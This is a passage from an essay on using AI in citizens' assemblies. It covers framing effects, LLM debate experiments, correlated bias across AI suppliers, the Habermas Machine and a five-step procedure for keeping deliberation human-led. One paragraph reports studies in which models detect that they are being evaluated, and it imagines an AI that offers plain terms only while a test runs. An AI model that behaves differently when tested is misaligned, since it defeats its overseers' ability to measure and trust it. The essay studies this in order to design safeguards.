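The timing of competing messages also affects what people conclude. Chong and Druckman found in 2010 that the messages neutralised each other when people received them together, but when days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one. People who thought carefully about the earlier message tended to stick with it. An assembly that hears one supplier in March and its rival in May could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that hears both on the same day.

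Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found that frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behavior. The effects were also small in the more realistic studies in which frames competed. They conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars think. This is good evidence that hearing a rival description protects people from framing, at least on political issues, where they usually know that there are two sides. But a committee that has only heard "branch" may not know that a rival word exists.

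On a heated question, people may follow their party whatever words are used to describe the issue. *Framing Effects* describes a survey experiment during a Swiss referendum on immigration policy, in which frames moved voters further towards the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favoured. The effect was strongest among voters who knew little and supported the party most closely associated with the issue. If copied minds became a party issue, a test comparing rival suppliers might find no difference between them because each supplier's concepts had driven the same people further apart.

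All of this supports keeping the groups separate until they have answered. If the group using "dormant" and the group using "backup" are mixed before then, the organisers will see which word people preferred but won't know what they would have concluded with either word alone.

### Letting the AIs debate instead

An assembly short of time might leave out the human groups and ask several AIs to debate the question until they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tried this with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took the 1,000 posts that had most divided human readers on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. The models had up to four rounds to agree on a verdict, such as that the poster was at fault, the poster was not, or everybody was.

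In one format, the models answered each round at the same time and then saw each other's answers. GPT rarely revised its opening verdict, doing so in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. In those same debates, Claude revised its verdict 28.2% of the time and Gemini 41.2%. In the other format, the models took turns, and GPT was the most likely of the three to adopt the other model's verdict. Nearly 90% of the debates between Claude and GPT ended in agreement in the first round when Claude went first, compared with about 40% when GPT did.

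Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured this with a statistical model. The odds that GPT would give a particular verdict were 9.2 times higher if another model had already given it in the same round. If GPT's chance of choosing that verdict would otherwise have been 50%, this raised it to about 90%. From the same starting point, the chance rose to 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude, which is practically no change for Claude. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, an earlier verdict from another model roughly halved the odds that it would give the same one.

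When the models answered together, the one that wouldn't change its verdict had the most influence on the final verdict. When they took turns, it was often the one that spoke first. Neither holding firm nor speaking first is a reason to think the verdict was right. Telling the models to value agreement as much as correctness didn't remove the problem. All of them changed their verdicts more often, but they agreed no more often.

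The models' reasons are harder to interpret. When two models agreed on a verdict, they typically appealed to about three of the same five values. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap grew by 30–60%. Claude and Gemini often adopted values that GPT had raised, such as personal autonomy. GPT's reasons may have persuaded them, or a model that switches sides may also borrow the reasons for its new side.

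The scoring also depended on a supplier. Another AI labelled the values using a list of 48, which the researchers had drawn from a study of people's conversations with Claude. They acknowledge that this may have made some patterns easier to see than others. Organisers who ask an AI to sort people's written reasons would have the same problem.

The researchers ran each debate only once, and newer models that reason at length before answering may behave differently. Still, an assembly that consults several AIs should collect their opening answers separately, as it would with people, and vary the speaking order if the AIs take turns.

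An AI's skill as an advocate can also distort the comparison. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. In its simultaneous debates, each model argued for both sides of every question, because some positions are easier to defend than others. A rival-supplier test could similarly have each AI explain its own categories to some groups and its rival's to others. This would help the organisers begin to separate the effect of the categories from the effect of the AI explaining them, but it would double the number of AI combinations they have to test.

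### Suppliers that share a slant

Agreement between suppliers is weak evidence if they learned from similar material. Suppose that people's considered view is V, that every supplier pushes them by the same amount c, and that supplier i adds a push uᵢ of its own. Then

conclusion under supplier i = V + c + uᵢ

If V is 20 units, c is 10, and the two suppliers' own pushes are 2 and −1, their groups end up at 32 and 29. When the organisers subtract one result from the other, c cancels out and leaves a gap of only 3 units. The conclusion therefore looks secure, even though both groups are about 10 units from where they would have been without the suppliers' influence.

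More AIs of the same kind add very little. If the pushes of k suppliers have a correlation of r with each other, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent suppliers. With a correlation of 0.6, five AIs are worth about 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.6. However many the assembly consults, the figure never reaches 1.7.

Nobody has measured this correlation for moral concepts, and the evidence is mixed. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots from three companies moved people's values in the same direction. In the Reddit debates, Claude and GPT gave the same opening verdict 66% of the time. That figure overstates their agreement, because both usually cleared the poster and would both have done so in about 44% of cases even if their verdicts were unrelated. However, two models can reach different verdicts while dividing a problem into the same considerations.

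Groups that use human-made concepts can reveal a slant that all the AIs share, unless the people who made those concepts share it too. For example, a panel of economists who read the same newspapers that an AI learned from might also compare the richest 1% with everyone else.

### Groups that can't start again

People can't clear a concept out of their minds the way a chemist can wash a flask before repeating an experiment. Many of the students who forgot the word "depathapy" kept the idea.

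The organisers therefore need new people for every test. They could give half the groups supplier A's concepts and then B's, and the other half B's and then A's. If all the groups reach the same conclusions, the order probably didn't matter. If each group stays close to the conclusions it reached with its first supplier's concepts, the organisers have learned that early concepts have a lasting influence, but they still can't say what people would have concluded without them.

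The problem gets worse as a concept spreads. Once every newspaper has called the scans dormants for ten years, the organisers will find nobody to put in the comparison groups. They could look for people in a distant country that uses another word, but those people would also differ in religion, law and much else. The organisers would do better to run the test in the first weeks after a term appears, when most people haven't heard it. An assembly could also keep some members away from the AI until after the test.

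A supplier may also behave differently because of the test. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite several studies in which models could infer that researchers were evaluating them and changed their behaviour. An AI that recognised a rival-supplier test might offer plain, familiar terms until it was over. The organisers could make this harder by taking the AI's terms from records of ordinary sessions held before anyone announced a test. But if tests became routine, companies would have a reason to train their systems to offer concepts close to those of the human panels. That would remove some harmful concepts, along with any that were better than the panels' own.

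### Finding suppliers that differ

The best remedy for a shared slant is to choose suppliers that learned from different material. Developers could train a language model only on text from before 1900, or mainly on text in languages that are scarce in most commercial systems' training data. Organisers could ask religious orders, trade unions, farmers or disability groups to describe the problem in their own terms. They could also ask an AI to divide the problem in a way that its usual division leaves out, though it would still be relying on the same training.

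Each of these suppliers has faults. A model trained on nothing written after 1900 might bring back nineteenth-century ideas about race and women, and someone would have to explain to it what a computer is. A union may have an interest in how many units digital workers get. These faults matter less than they would in a sole adviser, because the test needs suppliers with different biases and can use one that nobody would trust alone.

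Whoever chooses the suppliers will probably think of those whose ideas already seem reasonable to them. A lottery among many candidates would reduce this bias, but somebody would still have to list the candidates. Even a wide range of suppliers can't show which conclusion is right. If groups taught by monks, unions and four AIs all gave digital minds about 27 units, they could share a mistake that predates all their suppliers, such as the assumption that one body has one mind.

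The suppliers could also all lack the same concept. Suppose organisers had run this test in 1970 on whether someone like Carmita Wood deserved unemployment benefit, with employers, churches, unions and judges as the suppliers. The groups might well have agreed that she had left her job for personal reasons. The organisers could have done better by adding a group with no glossary, made up of women who had left jobs for reasons they found hard to describe, but they would first have had to suspect that those women had something in common.

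## Keeping a deliberation period led by people

An assembly that records, translates and compares its terms may still wonder whether its members or its AI are leading the deliberation. "Led by people" can mean at least four things:

- People hold the final vote.
- People understand the reasons for the decision.
- People author the concepts, meaning that they had a real chance to choose the ones they use.
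- The outcome depends on people's views, so it would have been different if they had started with different ones.

A deliberation can pass some of these tests and fail others:

| What happens | Final vote | Understanding | Authorship | Dependence on views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members vote to delete whichever copies the AI says are not tavic, whatever they thought before | Yes | No | No | No |
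| A company acts on the predicted opinions of a simulated public | No | No | No | Yes |
| Members coin their own terms and explain their reasons, but a minister has already decided | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Members divide 100 units of protection on a form whose categories the AI chose | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, describes existing platforms that simulate a public by building an artificial population from data about people's behaviour and asking it questions. If the data are good, the answers reflect what people think, but nobody listens to anyone or learns anything in the process.

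The form in the last row shows why it is not enough for the outcome to depend on people's views. With three kinds of digital mind listed, members whose considered view was 20 units ended up at 40. If their considered view had been 30, they would have ended up at 45. The outcome changes with their views, but the longer form still adds 13.3 units compared with the shorter one, whatever those views are.

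Sometimes starting views should make no difference. If engineers show that the company can restart any scan, members who doubted this should change their minds. The fourth test is therefore more useful for differences in values than for mistakes about facts.

### A machine that drafts the agreement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is one of the best-tested AI systems for group deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom for their paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

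In a typical session, five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the machine uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, write criticisms of the winner and rank the revised versions.

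Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were trained volunteers, not professionals, and this comparison did not include a round of criticism. In other experiments, agreement within groups rose by about eight points, measured as the gap between the percentages for and against a proposal. It did not rise in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions.

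The machine does fairly well at basing its statements on people's views. Its first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, which matched the average size of the minority, and its revised drafts gave them 36%.

It is less clear who came up with the concepts. In 67% of responses, participants said that the group statement expressed their current view better than their own written opinion. In 60%, they said their view had not changed. In at least a quarter of responses, therefore, participants said both, preferring the machine's wording for a view they thought they already held. That wording may simply have been clearer, but a new distinction could enter in the same way without participants feeling that they had changed their minds.

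The researchers' check for bias would probably miss this. They placed each statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, and 96% fell within the range of the group's own opinions. "Dormants deserve protection if their families ask for it" would pass because it falls between keeping every scan and deleting them all, even though the word "dormants" would suggest to both sides that the scans are asleep.

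Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the population. On five of nine questions, opinion tended to move the same way across groups. Support for reducing the number of prisoners, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no sign that groups whose statements favoured a proposal more strongly moved further towards it. But the same machine wrote every group's statements, so comparing groups could not reveal a framing that all the statements shared.

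Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design is based on a narrow idea of deliberation. It makes agreement the goal, keeps participants apart and has them only write two short texts and judge two sets of statements. An AI also generated the questions from examples the designers had written. One example asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which may suggest that they have already gone up. Palomo Hernández accepts that groups could use the machine with their own questions.

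Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that the process counts as deliberation, since nobody meets. But people may be more honest in private, and Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. The comparison groups in Tessler and colleagues' experiments read each other's opinions but did not talk, so the experiments don't show whether the machine works better than an ordinary conversation.

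According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the machine had no method for making its drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates. An assembly could improve on this by requiring drafts that divide the question in different ways, so that members choose between concepts as well as compromises.

### Ideas from an AI, reasons from people

Another approach is to let AI suggest ideas but not justify them. Luca Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, borrows a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew between how someone discovers an idea and why others should accept it. A chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but she needs experiments to show that she is right. Rivelli proposes five criteria for using AI in ethical decisions:

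1. Identifiable people supply the decisive values and endorse the final justification.
2. AI helps only with discovery, and its output does not count as a reason.
3. Proposals take the form of step-by-step rules that people can check.
4. A human-only group accepts, amends or rejects each proposal, and records its reasons and any dissent.
5. People monitor the results and must revise or revoke a rule if the results differ from what they expected.

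Rivelli considers the objection that the human group would approve whatever the AI produced. He replies that the group would choose among several proposals, could reject them all, and would have to write its own argument for its choice. These measures protect well against deferring to a recommendation, but less well against a concept that all the proposals share. Suppose an AI offers three rules, which keep dormants for 10, 20 or 50 years. The group could argue carefully for the 20-year rule without asking whether the scans are asleep, as the word "dormants" implies.

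Keeping deliberation led by people is difficult because they discover a concept at one stage and go on using it at the next. In Rivelli's procedure, software first finds groups of related words in the existing literature, and an AI can help researchers name the groups. Those names may then appear in the problem summary that everyone else works from.

Chwalisz and colleagues found that facilitators worried about the same kind of work. One told them that sorting a group's ideas into themes "is the heart of the process". An AI could sort them much faster, but it would then be choosing the group's categories.

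Chwalisz and colleagues suggest judging a tool by what people can do after someone takes it away. People who have trained with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one. By this standard, an assembly loses very little by using automatic transcription and translation. Members who revise an AI's first summary instead of writing their own lose some practice, but this may be worth it. If an AI makes sense of the discussion for them, they no longer do the activity that makes it deliberation. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few of these tools have been tested this way, so their judgements rest mainly on reasoning.

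AI can help people with wording without changing what they think. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people in divisive political conversations an assistant that suggested messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, but policy positions did not measurably change. The biased autocomplete tools did shift attitudes, perhaps because they favoured one answer.

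Chwalisz and colleagues leave open one hard case, in which an AI produces a better recommendation that people understand but could not have produced themselves. Such a recommendation can pass the tests of voting and understanding but still fail the test of authorship. An assembly could reasonably accept it if the decision can be reversed, then look for other ways of dividing the problem.

### Recording values behind the slogans

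People could also protect their values by recording them in a form that does not depend on anyone's preferred words. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a system that stores values as ordinary text may mistake its own suggestions for its users' values. If a member accepts the word "dormant" during a long conversation, the text may not show that the AI suggested it. A slogan such as "family values" can also stand for either a detailed view about children or loyalty to a political side, which leaves the system open to capture by "whoever controls the framing".

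Edelman and colleagues want records with more structure. In one version, a record lists what someone pays attention to when making a choice, except what matters to them only as a means to something else. A member might record that she considers whether the person asked to be kept and whether anyone is waiting for them, instead of writing "protect dormants". If the AI later calls the scans "backups", the assembly can still see from her record what to check.

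Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues have tried this with a process called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first cited an instruction from the Bible, but on reflection said they would look for chances for her to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

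People can find a process fair without knowing how much it influenced them. The interviewer was an AI, so it may have contributed to the values it recorded. A believer might also object that obeying scripture was her value, and that the interview replaced it with a milder one that suited the format. Edelman and colleagues say structured models of value are still mostly theoretical and have few working examples. An assembly that uses them should have people conduct the first interviews, and should keep the original answers beside the structured ones.

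### A procedure in five steps

Before the AI joins, members can privately write down what they care about in their own words and sort some test cases, such as whether deleting a scan harms anyone. The group can later use this wording to translate to and from the AI's concepts, and compare answers to see who has changed their mind.

They don't show where people got their concepts. Some members will have talked to a chatbot at home, and whoever writes the questions will influence the answers. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped build a Japanese tool for reflecting before a discussion, warns that even the order of the questions matters. Chwalisz and colleagues quote him calling a tool "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience) if it puts words in people's mouths and presents them as self-expression.

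**Members admit AI terms in stages.** At first, the AI only transcribes, translates between languages and answers factual questions in the members' own words. Later it can propose a few new terms at a time, each with a provenance record and at least one rival term. Members quarantine each new term until it passes the translation test.

This slows down steering through vocabulary, but the AI can still choose which facts to mention and which concepts to leave out.

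**Some groups should deliberate without AI.** They provide a comparison for the rival-supplier test, so organisers need to keep recruiting people who have not picked up the AI's terms. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both kinds of group share. The groups that use AI could occasionally meet without it to see whether they can still explain their conclusions.

**Adopted terms should have an expiry date.** Suppose the assembly adopts "dormant" for one year. When the year ends, the word lapses unless members vote to renew it. Before voting, they find out which conclusions rely on the word, argue for those conclusions again without it, and listen to people who have never used it. Members who want to keep the word have to make a case for it, whereas words normally stay in use because nobody objects.

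Rivelli's fifth criterion does something similar for rules, but it depends on people noticing disappointing results. A bad concept of a person may never produce a result that looks bad to the people who use it, so a fixed date is safer.

Frequent reviews would give opponents repeated chances to get rid of good terms. If "sexual harassment" had come up for review every year, employers could have argued against it each time. The assembly could therefore double the time between reviews after each renewal, from one year to two, then four, and so on. A term would need only ten reviews in about a thousand years, but the last interval would be 512 years, and nobody at the end of it would remember the previous vote. Limiting the interval to 25 years would let every generation review the term, but would require a little over 40 reviews in a thousand years.

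As the "depathapy" experiment suggests, expiry removes a word more easily than the idea behind it.

**Delay irreversible decisions.** The company keeps Ada's scan until the earlier steps are complete. This limits the damage from any steering that they missed.

Someone still has to decide what counts as irreversible, and the AI could influence that too. It might describe deleting old scans as "consolidating the archive". The assembly can guard against this by treating a step as irreversible unless an engineer has shown how to undo it. Steps that are each reversible can also become hard to undo as a group. If the assembly passes fifty minor rules about dormants, it could easily repeal any one of them, but by then people would have learned to think of the scans as dormants.

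### Written rules for the AI

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. An assembly might hope that a rule about respecting users' independent thinking would help keep deliberation led by people. Edelman and colleagues are sceptical of rules written in ordinary language, because the model has to interpret them in each new situation. Suppose a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, and its rules tell it to be helpful. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

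A rule about independent thinking would be similarly open to interpretation. If an AI calls stored scans "dormants", people could say that it helps members think by giving them a convenient word, or that it does part of their thinking for them. A promise not to manipulate anyone might not cover the word, since the AI may have had no aim in choosing it.

The assembly would do better with commitments it can check. For example, it could require the AI to mark every term it introduces, offer an alternative, and return to the members' own words whenever they ask. Members could then read fifty of the AI's replies and count how often it complied.

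Developers can involve the public in writing their rules, but someone has to design the consultation. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the programme and found that the teams shared several mostly unspoken assumptions. The paper encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

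### What the procedure costs

The most obvious drawback of a deliberation period led by people is that it takes longer. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a public consultation on how to allocate kidneys for transplant in the United States. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting system, but the process took 20 years, and patients needed kidneys throughout. AI can save time on some tasks without choosing the concepts. For example, it can translate a speech immediately, while members still take a month to decide what to call a stored scan.

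The procedure also delays useful ideas. Someone in Carmita Wood's position, who knows that something is wrong but can't describe it, might have to wait months for a word that the AI could have offered on the first day. The assembly could make an exception for members who ask for help with an experience they can't express. The AI would give them several possible descriptions, which they could discuss with others who had similar experiences before anyone adopted a term.

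Members also differ in skill. Writing down one's values first is easier for people who write often, and Chwalisz and colleagues point out that people with more time and education are more likely to read long briefing papers. A member who finds writing difficult could speak to a human interviewer instead. AI can also help. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and each member received an AI summary that a facilitator had checked. But language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't speak standard English, so a system like the Habermas Machine could represent those people less accurately.

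Pressure from rivals who don't wait is the hardest drawback of a deliberation period to control. Edelman and colleagues warn that countries that rely on human decision-making may lose many of the advantages of AI and struggle to compete. They suggest that AI representatives, guided by structured records of people's values, could negotiate as fast as other AIs. Outcomes might then still depend on people's views, but people would no longer vote on each decision and might not understand the reasons in time to object.

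A rough calculation can help an assembly decide whether to wait. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that waiting would prevent a wrong irreversible choice, q is the chance that no rival makes that choice anyway, L is the loss if someone does, and C is the cost of waiting. Suppose p is 10%. If there are no rivals, q is 1, and waiting is worthwhile when the loss would be more than 10 times the cost. If there is an even chance that a rival will act first, the loss has to be more than 20 times the cost.

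Storing Ada's scan is cheap and nobody else can delete the file, so the company should wait. A country deciding whether to settle other star systems might lose a lot by waiting and have a low q. An agreement with its rivals would raise q, and the country could gain more from that than from another year spent testing its concepts.
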